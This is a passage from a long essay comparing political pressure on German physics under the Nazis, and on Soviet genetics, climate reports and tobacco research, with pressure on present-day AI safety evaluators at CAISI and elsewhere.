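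Such a comparison would also miss self-censorship that was equally common at both groups of universities. There was probably little of this, because papers from the less dependent American universities showed no change relative to British papers. On this evidence, accommodation is real but more modest than the surveys suggest, at least among economists.

### Evidence from computing and AI

SciOPS included computer scientists, but the SciOPS article does not report their answers separately. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to AI evaluation. European researchers submitted a paper on diversity to a leading software engineering journal with an American publisher. The editor asked them to tone it down because of an executive order on diversity programmes, although the order concerned government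 funding and had no authority over what journals print. One request was to replace "ensuring diversity" with "ensuring accuracy".

Those two phrases make different claims, so the editor was asking for a change of content. The authors refused, and a journal or conference outside the United States later accepted the paper. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues do not blame the editor, who feared for colleagues' jobs and explained the reasons openly. Had the authors agreed, readers would have seen only an ordinary paper about accuracy. The same article draws on a survey of 280 software engineering researchers, which did not ask about political pressure, and only a handful of them brought it up.

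None of these studies covers the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, and none checks whether a scientist's conclusions still followed from the data. There is therefore very little evidence that AI evaluators have changed a conclusion to avoid political trouble. CAISI's evaluations reportedly no longer include results on censorship and propaganda. Evaluators may have dropped these on their own initiative to avoid such trouble, but an order or a shortage of staff could equally explain the change. Researchers could test directly whether political pressure affects evaluators' judgement by giving them identical transcripts under different developers' names and comparing the scores.

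Many people in the AI industry are not afraid to speak in public. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the automation of AI development. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. White House officials had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for saying similar things, so if fear of speaking out were widespread, many of these people would probably not have signed.

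Signing did not take much courage, though, because the letter asked the government for help rather than criticizing it. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, and OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

An earlier letter is better evidence against a general chilling effect. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same demand, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take over the work. The employees were opposing the government, and possibly their own employers' interests, when they could see the possible consequences.

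Neither letter shows how many people wanted to sign but did not dare. Engineers in high demand also risk less by signing than a civil servant who tests models for the government or a researcher on a visa. Someone who signs publicly might still choose the lenient scoring rule at work, where no one is watching.

### Telling prudence from accommodation

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to hold back. A biologist who leaves out the recipe for a pathogen is protecting the public, even if the government is pleased. The difference lies in whether the decision depends on the danger or on the politics, so the formal test applies here as well. Let W be the decision to withhold or soften something, H the harm that openness would do to other people, and A a political attribute, such as whether the finding embarrasses an official. Prudence satisfies

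P(W | H, A) = P(W | H)

A prudent evaluator would withhold equally dangerous details from reports that help the government and reports that hurt it. In a single case, outsiders can check whether the researcher can name the harm and who would suffer it, withholds only the dangerous part, and tells readers that something is missing. Prudent researchers can usually admit an omission, but accommodation often works only if nobody notices it.

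By this standard, the Notgemeinschaft's ban on fellowships was the worst kind of accommodation, since a fellowship for a Jewish chemist endangered nobody. Schäfer's vote also fails the standard, because it depended on the ministry's opinion. Removing "gay" from a grant application fails it too, but failing the standard does not make a person blameworthy. A researcher who disguises a useful health study to keep its funding may do more good than one who insists on the word and loses the money.

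The hardest recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

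*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), reposted by interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google raised the alarm themselves, telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but believed that with enough computing power they plausibly could. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

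On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography". They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Restricting access looks prudent. The companies could identify the harm, which would fall on everyone who uses a bank or sends a private message, and they reported it before anyone asked them to stop. They also told the public that they were withholding something. Stopping the research would be harder to justify, because the same work can show which systems are safe and how to repair the others. In "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less" (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, since nobody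 can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

The companies also have reasons to please the NSA that are unrelated to encryption. Since June the agency has helped run the government's classified testing of their models, and interstice highlights VandeHei's report that it has privately "rejected or pulled back" some of them. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may want certain weaknesses to stay secret. A company that paused because it feared an attack on the banks would look the same from outside as one that paused to get its next model approved. An internal assessment of the danger, dated before the NSA's request, would be good evidence of prudence, as would a decision to warn the users of a vulnerable system even when the agency would rather keep the weakness for itself.

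## What the dismissals and the doctrine did to German physics

German physicists changed their speeches and prizes to suit the regime far more than they changed their published results, yet in 1942 the head of the German Physical Society warned that Germany had fallen behind the United States. The expulsions that began in 1933 and the doctrine that Lenard and Stark promoted were two causes of the decline, but popular accounts often merge them into a single story in which the Nazis drove out Einstein and replaced his physics with a racial one.

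In *Peer Effects in Science* (2008), the economist Fabian Waldinger calculated that German universities dismissed 13.6 per cent of their physicists and 13.1 per cent of their chemists in 1933 and 1934. The rates were almost the same, although chemists faced no campaign comparable to the one against relativity.

### Students who lost their professors

The most talented students tend to choose the strongest departments, so comparing strong departments with weak ones does not show how much professors matter to their students. The ideal experiment would be to remove professors from some departments at random and follow the students' careers. The Nazi government unintentionally did something similar when it dismissed professors for their ancestry or politics, regardless of how their students were doing. Losses varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin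 five of 13, while Hamburg and the University of Munich lost none.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used these differences to study 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. It scored each professor by the citations to articles they had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, and each department by its professors' average score. If three professors score 1, 2 and 3, their department scores 2. Dismissing the best of them lowers the average to 1.5, but dismissing the weakest raises it to 2.5. In Germany, the dismissals lowered the average in some departments and raised it in others. Overall, the dismissed mathematicians were more productive than those who stayed. They made up 18 per cent of the professors but produced 47 per cent of the output, weighted by citations.

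Waldinger then compared how students' results changed after 1933 in departments that lost good mathematicians and in departments that did not. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen's appeal to gifted students, and of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the general fall in student numbers. It assumes that results in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the dismissals, and Waldinger checked that the trends were similar before 1933.

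The table shows the estimated benefit to a student of a rise of one standard deviation in the quality of the department. (A standard deviation measures how far departments typically lie from the average.)

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
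| Had any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and students whose departments declined by the same amount suffered equally large losses. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated and could no longer supervise anyone. Their posts often stayed empty for years, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary. At a banquet in 1934, the education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more".

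Many Jewish students also gave up their studies because they were constantly humiliated or were fleeing Germany. Their departure could have distorted the results, but these barely changed when Waldinger left Jewish students out. The study covers only mathematics, which is a more serious limitation for the history of physics. Physics students probably depended on their professors in much the same way, but the exact figures may not apply to them.

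### Colleagues who stayed, and the bombing

The professors who kept their posts seem to have worked much as before. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) found no evidence that physicists, chemists or mathematicians became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. In a 2008 draft of the article, Waldinger also examined the loss of colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics, and again found no effect.

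According to the draft, however, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a physicist's productivity by 12.5 per cent and a chemist's by 16.5 per cent, but only if the two had written together in the previous four years. These draft figures deserve less weight than the published result. In another version of the study, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests that students suffered, while most professors did not, because an established professor has contacts at other universities and a student depends on whoever is teaching in the department.

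A department can lose much of its output even if nobody who stays becomes less productive. If nine of its ten physicists each publish two papers a year and the tenth publishes six, the department publishes 24. If the government dismisses the tenth, the total falls by a quarter, to 18.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the loss of scientists with damage from bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Money can rebuild a laboratory fairly quickly, but a department without good scientists trains fewer good successors and probably attracts fewer too. Buildings and equipment may matter more today, when many experiments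 need very expensive machines.

In 1936, an official who judged the dismissals by the remaining professors' work would have seen little harm. But Germany had lost the papers that the dismissed scientists were now writing abroad, and its students had lost training whose value would show only later in their careers. Science as a whole lost less than Germany did, because many of the exiles continued their research.

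None of this evidence measures the effect of Deutsche Physik. Waldinger's method compares departments, so it cannot detect harm that a policy did to all of them equally, and the studies of students and of colleagues who stayed cover only the years up to 1938. Historians have to judge the doctrine's effect from appointments, funding and publications.

### Whether the regime adopted the doctrine

Walker argues that the Nazi leaders never made a deliberate, coordinated attempt to control or distort science, mainly because most of them did not think it important enough. Ambitious Nazis were fighting for control of almost every area of German life, and Stark's bid to rule physics was one of these fights, though many people at the time took it for state policy. Hoffmann and Walker (2006), in *Zwischen Autonomie und Anpassung*, put his following at only a few dozen physicists, most of them fairly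 young.

Walker adds that Stark's policies differed little from those of his successors, apart from his refusal to support modern physics. All of them funded some basic research but gave priority to applied work, much of it military. Walker compares Deutsche Physik to the SA, the party's paramilitary force, which helped Hitler take power and then became a nuisance. Similarly, calls for an "Aryan" science helped the Nazis bring the scientific professions into line, but a few years later the leadership no longer needed them.

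Other accounts put more weight on the damage. Ball writes that antisemitism threatened to determine what kind of physics Germans could do, and gives examples from departments the movement's supporters controlled. At Heidelberg, Lenard's colleagues treated his successor, Walther Bothe, so badly that Bothe left for another institute in the city. In Munich, Sommerfeld's successor, Wilhelm Müller, had an assistant named Ludwig Glaser, a former student of Stark's. Glaser's racism was so extreme that he became a liability and ended up in Poland and then Prague.

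Waldinger's results for mathematics suggest that such appointments harmed students as well as disappointing the faculty. A government can let a doctrine's supporters run a department without adopting the doctrine itself. Hitler had never endorsed Müller's views, and the journals still printed articles on relativity, but neither fact helped a student who arrived in Munich in 1940 to learn quantum theory.

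The two views are compatible, since Walker mostly describes what the leadership wanted, and Ball agrees that the authorities eventually ignored Deutsche Physik. The scale of the harm supports Walker, because the expulsions did far more damage than the doctrine. The dismissals removed more than one physicist in eight within two years, while the movement won only a few important posts. Funding for theory also resumed after Stark lost control of the Notgemeinschaft. Waldinger, citing the historian Alan Beyerchen, reports a consensus that the movement never had a strong effect on the physics community as a whole.

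### Why the doctrine lost

Stark's quarrels did much to weaken Deutsche Physik. In 1936 he expected to become president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran many of Germany's leading research institutes. Ball explains that the minister, Rust, distrusted him because he had sided with Rust's rivals in the party. Rust was willing to accept Lenard, the founder of Deutsche Physik, instead, but Lenard declined because of his age. The movement therefore missed its chance to lead the society for reasons unrelated to whether relativity was true. Stark also lost his post at the Notgemeinschaft and control of the PTR's budget that year.

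Stark's opponents were also better organized than he was. After he attacked Heisenberg in early 1936, an official at the education ministry advised Heisenberg to find out what other physicists thought. Heisenberg, Max Wien and Hans Geiger wrote a letter demanding an end to the attacks for the sake of Germany's reputation abroad. They sent it to 75 professors, and nearly all of them signed. Physicists also looked for patrons in the regime and, as Walker notes, became much more successful at this than Stark. An early result was Himmler's decision in 1938 that Heisenberg was too valuable for Germany to lose.

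Defenders of modern physics argued that industry and the armed forces needed it. The best-known statement of this argument is Carl Ramsauer's memorandum of January 1942. Ramsauer ran the research laboratory of AEG, a large electrical company. He had studied under Lenard, which made it hard for the movement to attack him. He addressed the memorandum to Rust, but Hoffmann and Walker explain that his intended readers were the armed forces and the armaments ministry.

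Ramsauer gave four reasons for the decline of German physics. University institutes received only a fraction of the money they needed. Germany was neglecting theoretical physics, in which it had once been far ahead of the United States. Universities had not always filled their chairs on merit, and the best physicists no longer found an academic career attractive. He admired the Americans for training a large generation of young researchers who were content in their work and cooperated well.

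Ramsauer did not include the dismissals among his four reasons, although they had removed some of the people who had made German physics strong. He could hardly have blamed them in a memorandum to Rust, whose ministry had helped carry them out. But the omission gave his readers no reason to reconsider the dismissals. A general could accept everything in the memorandum, conclude that Germany needed more money for physics and better appointments, and still believe that Jewish physicists should be excluded.

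Rust never replied, which Hoffmann and Walker attribute to the weakness of his ministry. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that the memorandum was very depressing, but that Ramsauer believed Germany could catch up, given time.

Deutsche Physik had already lost most of its influence by then, so the memorandum did not defeat it. Hoffmann and Walker argue that Ramsauer used the movement as a convenient opponent while pursuing his larger aim of gaining money and standing for physics by making it part of the war effort. The memorandum is better evidence of which arguments powerful Nazis would listen to. Few of them could judge quantum mechanics for themselves, but they supported it because competent physicists promised it would be useful and the Americans seemed to be gaining from it.

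### The post-war story of resistance

After the war, Ramsauer, his former deputy Wolfgang Finkelnburg and Ernst Brüche described the DPG's conflict with Deutsche Physik as brave opposition to the Nazis. They published this account in *Physikalische Blätter*, which Brüche edited and which became the society's unofficial voice. The account appealed to physicists who wanted to believe that defending good science had also meant opposing the regime.

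Historians reject this story for several reasons. Hoffmann and Walker found that the DPG had mostly stayed out of the conflict to avoid confronting the government. By the time Ramsauer attacked the movement, it was already weak, and he was offering the regime help with its war. He also published his memorandum without telling readers that he had cut his approval of the campaign against Einstein and the passages linking physics to the arms industry.

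Some physicists who were committed Nazis, such as Herbert Stuart and Pascual Jordan, did not follow Deutsche Physik, and Himmler, the head of the SS, protected Heisenberg. Rejecting Stark's physics is therefore very weak evidence of what someone thought of Hitler.

After 1945 many people also exaggerated how much courage the memorial for Fritz Haber took. Planck organized the ceremony in January 1935, a year after Haber died in exile, and the DPG co-sponsored it. The education ministry forbade professors to attend. Planck held the event anyway, but assured the ministry that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society was loyal to Hitler and that nobody would say anything open to misinterpretation. Most professors stayed away, and some sent their wives. Hoffmann and Walker still consider it the high point of scientists' public dissent from the regime's science policy, which shows how little dissent there was.

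Max von Laue comes closest to fitting the post-war story. He opposed Stark in Würzburg and also kept him out of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, and the regime did not punish Laue for either. Ball reports that Laue told Einstein in 1937 he hated the Nazis so much he had to be close to them. But in 1933 even Laue had privately reproached Einstein for speaking out on politics.

The usefulness of physics helped defeat the false doctrine of Deutsche Physik, but it did almost nothing for the physicists the government had dismissed. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, lost his chair in Berlin but went on to run a laboratory at Siemens and did military research during the war. Walker calls his case untypical and thinks that German industry did not welcome most dismissed physicists.

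The regime could use a theory without readmitting its author. In a 1943 article, Heisenberg argued that relativity would have emerged without Einstein, just as someone would have discovered America without Columbus. He may well have been right, and the argument made relativity easier to teach in Nazi Germany, but it also implied that Germany could do without Einstein. The DPG gave Max Born the Planck Medal in 1948, but it took several more years to apologize to its expelled members as a group and invite them back, and Einstein never rejoined.

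### Whether usefulness would correct a safety evaluation

A false theory of the atom gives wrong answers whenever someone uses it to calculate a spectrum, so people who need the right answer soon have a reason to abandon it. Some errors in AI safety evaluation would also come to light through use. If evaluators wrongly reported that a model resisted hijacking, thieves would soon exploit the weakness, and customers would complain or switch to another product.

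A mistake about a rare disaster could survive much longer. Suppose evaluators approve a model that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, while a model that deserved approval would have a chance of one in 10,000. An observer who at first thinks the model equally likely to be of either kind then sees ten years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent, for the dangerous model and about 99.9 per cent for the safe one. The observer should now believe that

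P(dangerous | ten quiet years) = 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.999) ≈ 47.5%

Ten years of experience have lowered the estimate only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would take almost 300 years to reach 95 per cent, compared with less than ten months at 1 per cent a day. Ramsauer could use American physics to show what Germany was missing, but an evaluator who doubted the approval would have no catastrophe to cite.

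Commercial and military users would also be likely to correct false alarms sooner than false reassurance about rare disasters. A developer loses sales when evaluators exaggerate a danger, so it has a reason to prove them wrong, and it has the money to do so. When evaluators underestimate a danger, the developer can sell the model and officials can use it, and both benefit from the mistake until something goes wrong. The people a catastrophe would harm may never have heard of the evaluation.

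## Whether the comparison with AI evaluation holds

If a mistaken verdict on a rare disaster can stand for decades, AI safety evaluation may be at least as vulnerable to politics as German physics was. The case for thinking so is an argument by analogy with four premises:

1. In Germany, political power over who judged physics, what physicists studied and what they could say changed scientific verdicts.
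2. Governments can control AI evaluation at the same points.
3. Governments are applying pressure at those points.
4. AI evaluation resists pressure no better than physics did, because its methods are unsettled, its evaluators are few and depend on access to models, and its errors surface late.

If all four premises are true, political pressure will probably distort some verdicts on AI safety. The argument depends on every premise, so moderate doubts add up. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent.

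### Testing the premises

Politics did change German physics, though a sceptic could point out that the journals went on printing relativity and that Deutsche Physik won only a few important posts. Politics changed verdicts on people, as when Himmler cleared Heisenberg, and it changed what evidence existed, because Stark refused to fund theoretical work. It had far less effect on what physicists concluded from a given measurement. The German case therefore gives more reason to expect missing tests and unpublished reports in AI than falsified scores.

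The two governments also differ in their control over the experts. The German state employed the country's professors, but the American government employs few of the people who test AI models. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. That description overlooks the government institutes, but a president cannot dismiss the staff of a private evaluator such as METR.

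A government can still put pressure on private evaluators through contracts, export controls and visas that affect the companies they depend on. It also has a newer way to control its own agencies. In May 2025 Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which tells agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. A White House spokeswoman told Nature (2025) that the order would help rebuild public trust, and accused the Biden administration of politicizing science with its diversity programmes. Taylor (2025) reports in *Scientists Debate Trump's 'Gold Standard Science' Order* that scientists disagree about the order's merit. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objects in The Hastings Center's *Gold Dust* that the order lets political appointees overrule peer-reviewed research.

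The order's principles are good, and many AI evaluations would fail them. The danger is that the officials who apply them could do so selectively. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an unreleased model, an official could reject the finding as irreproducible because no outsiders had access to the model, then accept a clean report on another model that was equally irreproducible.

Pressure from officials is harder to establish, because most of the American cases could have an innocent explanation. Security could explain the pause in CAISI's reports, and a conflict of interest could explain the removal of Collin Burns. Several ambiguous incidents can still add up to good evidence. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20 per cent chance, or odds of one to four, that officials want to influence evaluators. Five incidents then occur, each twice as likely if officials want this as if they do not.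 If the incidents are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, to eight to one, or about 89 per cent. But several of the real incidents involve the same quarrel with Anthropic. If the five provide only as much information as two independent incidents, the factor is 2² = 4, and the probability rises only to 50 per cent.

Bringing CAISSI's staff closer to the White House may reflect how this administration runs government science in general, although the effect on evaluators could be the same whatever the motive. *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) describes a similar change at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where a unit in the office of the agency's head replaced a formerly independent research office in 2025. Some of the pressure is well documented, including the sanctions that a federal judge found to be retaliation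 for Anthropic's speech. But nobody has shown that an official made an evaluator change a finding.

The claim that AI evaluation resists pressure no better than physics did is the weakest of the four. Outsiders can quickly repeat a published test on an open-weight model. News From The States (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, so there may soon be more testers. If the government dismisses a good evaluator, they can find another job without emigrating.

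These advantages largely disappear when the model is closed and unreleased, because few outsiders can test it. The most capable models are closed, so evaluation is weakest for the models where it matters most. The analogy therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that political pressure could distort what the public learns about unreleased models, mainly through missing or delayed reports.

### Where the two cases differ

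The Nazi government expelled scientists for their ancestry and later murdered millions of people, whereas nobody has persecuted AI evaluators for their race. This difference is practical as well as moral. The expulsions did far more harm to German physics than the doctrine did, so political pressure on AI evaluation should do much less damage without similar expulsions.

Americans also have courts, elections and a free press. Professors dismissed under the civil service law could not appeal, while Anthropic won one of its two cases against the government within six months. Newspapers reported the pause in CAISI's publications, and members of Congress demanded an explanation. These protections are slow and incomplete. The testing framework, for example, is still unpublished. Voters can remove officials who interfere, but each newly elected government can also redirect the evaluators.

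Physicists abroad kept working with relativity throughout the 1930s. That protected physics as a whole but did little for students in Munich. Foreign evaluators offer more protection today because Americans can freely read a British report on an American model. But the British institute needs American companies to give it access, and the American government could discourage them from granting it.

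The pressure in Germany came largely from scientists who wanted power. Stark and Lenard had a theory of what good physics was and their own candidates for vacant professorships. In the AI cases, the pressure mostly starts with officials, who have no rival method for testing a model. This makes the damage easier to repair, because the old methods will still be there when the officials leave. But evaluators also have less to argue with, since an order to stop publishing contains no scientific claim to refute, whereas Heisenberg could dispute Stark's account of the electron.

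### The objection to Nazi comparisons

In a 2005 editorial in *Science*, Caplan complained that nothing stops a debate about science faster than a comparison with the Nazis. The editorial, which appears in Bioethics Today's *Misusing the Nazi Analogy*, discusses Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American. Some politicians had likened the removal of her feeding tube to the treatment of Jews in concentration camps. The dispute in her case was over who could best represent her wishes, whereas the Nazis killed people they considered inferior or a burden on the economy. Caplan argued that careless comparisons like this mislead people about the present and demean the victims.

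*Forgetting the Holocaust*, a reply to Caplan in MercatorNet, concedes that Nazi comparisons alienate listeners but denies that the history is irrelevant. Caplan does not rule out Nazi comparisons altogether. *That Nazi Thing*, in First Things, quotes him as saying that people who see a likeness "must be specific about what they believe is similar between now and then".

Twenty years later Caplan made such a comparison himself. *Gold Dust* compares Trump's order to Nazi Germany on the grounds that in both, politicians get the last word on valid science. But its example is the racial hygiene that led to the Holocaust, and Caplan's earlier editorial had noted that these theories were prominent in mainstream German science and medicine by the 1920s. Many scientists accepted them before the Nazis could impose them, so the example is as much a warning about scientific opinion as about political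 interference. An open letter described in The College Fix's *Over 1500 faculty rip Trump's assault on science* also moves from the order to Nazi genocide. A reader who supports the order will probably take this as an accusation of mass murder and stop listening.

A comparison with Deutsche Physik will offend some people, but less than other comparisons with Nazi Germany, because it concerns appointments, funding and denunciation instead of the regime's worst crimes. Its main advantage is that historians can read the letters and personnel files in which German officials and physicists gave their reasons. Comparable American files on AI are mostly still secret.

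### The charge that safety researchers are the ideologues

Some critics think the AI safety field is the ideological party in this comparison. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that promotes independent testing. Many of these organizations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has funded much of the work on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The same people sit on several of their boards, and some staff have worked for AI companies.

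The charge has some merit. People who expect a catastrophe will test for the dangers they fear, and may read an ambiguous answer as a bad sign. A government that shared their beliefs could also press evaluators to find danger, and that pressure would fail the formal test as badly as pressure to find none.

The two complaints about money predict opposite errors. Donors who fear AI may welcome alarming results, while evaluators with ties to the companies have a reason to produce reassuring ones. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), an imaginary evaluator gives a company a favourable report partly in the hope of a job there. So knowing who pays an evaluator is not enough to predict which way the results will lean. Anyone who rejected a result only because effective altruists had paid for it would also be applying a political criterion. Unlike Stark, the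 Forum's members cannot dismiss their critics or cut off those critics' research money.

### Lysenko, climate reports and tobacco

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who denied the existence of genes and taught that plants pass on changes they acquire from their environment. He promised new crop varieties in two or three years, when geneticists needed four or five, and he blamed enemies when his methods failed. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, whom he had denounced, died in prison in 1943. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the doctrine became official in August 1948, at a session of the Soviet agricultural academy where Lysenko gave a speech that Stalin had reviewed. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and three of them recanted at once when Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report.

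The authorities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn alone, 66 of them professors. One plant breeder credited Lysenko's ideas for a wheat he had bred by genetic methods. Genetics fully returned to Soviet teaching and research only after Lysenko's last patron, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power in 1964.

The usefulness of physics helped to defeat Deutsche Physik in Germany, but in the Soviet Union promises of practical results kept Lysenko's false doctrine alive. Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, about 20 times the normal yield. Practical failure discredits a doctrine only if rulers hear about the failure and refuse excuses for it. Borinskaya and colleagues note that the importance of physics for nuclear weapons did prevent a planned Soviet session to condemn relativity and quantum theory.

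American officials under George W. Bush interfered less openly, changing the wording of government climate reports but leaving the scientists in their jobs. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007) counts at least 294 edits to a single plan for climate research that exaggerated uncertainty or played down human influence. Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil industry lobbyist, made the edits with his colleagues. Officials also changed a government scientist's testimony to Congress from saying that global warming "is playing" a role in stronger hurricanes to saying that it "may play" one. They decided which climate scientists could speak to reporters and cut the climate section from a report on air quality.

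The Cato Institute called such changes trivial, citing one that turned "difficult" into "extremely difficult". Many probably were trivial individually, but hundreds of small changes in one direction can alter a reader's overall impression. The committee's total covers only edits that weakened the findings, so it does not show how many strengthened them. Better evidence comes from Cooney himself, who, according to HuffPost, told a House hearing that he had made some changes "to align these communications with the administration's stated policy". By that account, the wording depended on policy as well as evidence. The episode also casts doubt on the claim in *Gold Dust* that American politicians had never before had the last word on credible science.

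Tobacco companies, working from outside the government, paid for biased research and then argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a similar danger in calls to delay AI regulation until there is more evidence. It notes that five of the seventeen people who wrote one prominent article making such a call had business affiliations that the article did not disclose.

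Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to document and report risks. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it favors adopting reporting rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a national AI institute. In response to the complaint that these measures create too much paperwork, the paper notes that the leading developers had already promised to carry out some of the most burdensome ones.

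Their comparison with tobacco is weaker than this argument. They set recent statements against AI regulation beside very similar ones from a 1965 witness on smoking and a 1990 opponent of climate action. But by 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, while in early 2025 nobody had observed a catastrophe caused by AI. A demand for evidence may therefore be reasonable for AI even if it was an excuse for tobacco.

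*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the comparison. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, which does not fit the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Companies could still be paying to spread doubt elsewhere. But AI developers also warn the public about their own products, which tobacco companies avoided doing for decades. ABC News also reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A cynic could answer that supporting a voluntary tester helps companies hold off compulsory rules.

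### What each model predicts

| Model | Who applies pressure | What changes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Physik | Scientists seeking power | Appointments and funding | Loyal researchers take over testing bodies and end whole lines of work |
| Lysenko | Rulers who adopt one doctrine | Permitted conclusions | Evaluators recant or lose their jobs over findings |
| Climate reports | White House staff | Wording of official reports | Drafts contain stronger findings than published versions |
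| Tobacco | Industry | The proof regulators require | Companies fund doubt and oppose reporting rules |

CAISI's recent history most resembles the climate case. White House officials restricted its publications, but no rival school of testing has taken over and no evaluator is known to have recanted. In the climate case, the House committee had about 27,000 pages of documents, whereas nobody outside the government has a draft CAISI report to compare with the published one. If Congress or a court obtained a draft in which "the model can write working attacks" was later changed to "the model may assist attackers", that would strongly support the comparison. If the drafts matched the published reports, suspicion should shift to the reports that were never published.

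Lysenkoism would become a better model than Deutsche Physik if CAISI dismissed an evaluator for reporting a danger and colleagues then withdrew similar findings. China's test for chatbots already resembles Lysenkoism in one respect, because the state decides which answers are acceptable. But those answers concern politics and history, not how AI works.

Knowing which companies benefited from any edits would help to distinguish commercial motives from loyalty. Edits that made every American model look safer would suggest that officials were protecting the industry, much as Cooney's edits helped oil companies. If the edits helped only companies on good terms with the president, the SS's reversal over Heisenberg would be a better comparison.

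## Protections for evaluators

In 1933 German science had two defences against a political appointee. Associations had legal rules for choosing a president, and elected bodies could reject a candidate. Stark faced both within a year. The legal rules failed almost at once, but the elected bodies held out longer.

### The vote to confirm Stark

The Notgemeinschaft was legally an association whose members elected the president, so the education minister, Bernhard Rust, broke its statutes when he installed Stark in June 1934. To cover this up, Rust organized a written vote. He told the 57 member institutions that they would not meet, for "reasons of cost", and sent each a form consenting to Stark's presidency. The form also gave Stark the power to bring the statutes closer to the government's goals.

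DFG reports that 47 members agreed. Four never replied, and Max Planck abstained for the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. The University of Munich refused, and four of the five academies withheld consent. The Prussian Academy left the form unsigned and wrote on it that the academy lacked the necessary authority. The Bavarian Academy objected to Stark himself because it considered him one-sided even within physics and unable to oversee a funder of every discipline.

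German civil law required a written vote to be unanimous, so Stark's appointment as president of the Notgemeinschaft should have failed when ten members did not consent. The ministry nevertheless declared on 3 August that the members had confirmed him, and on 14 August the court that kept the register of associations entered him as president. The unanimity rule could protect the Notgemeinschaft only if the court was willing to reject the minister's candidate.

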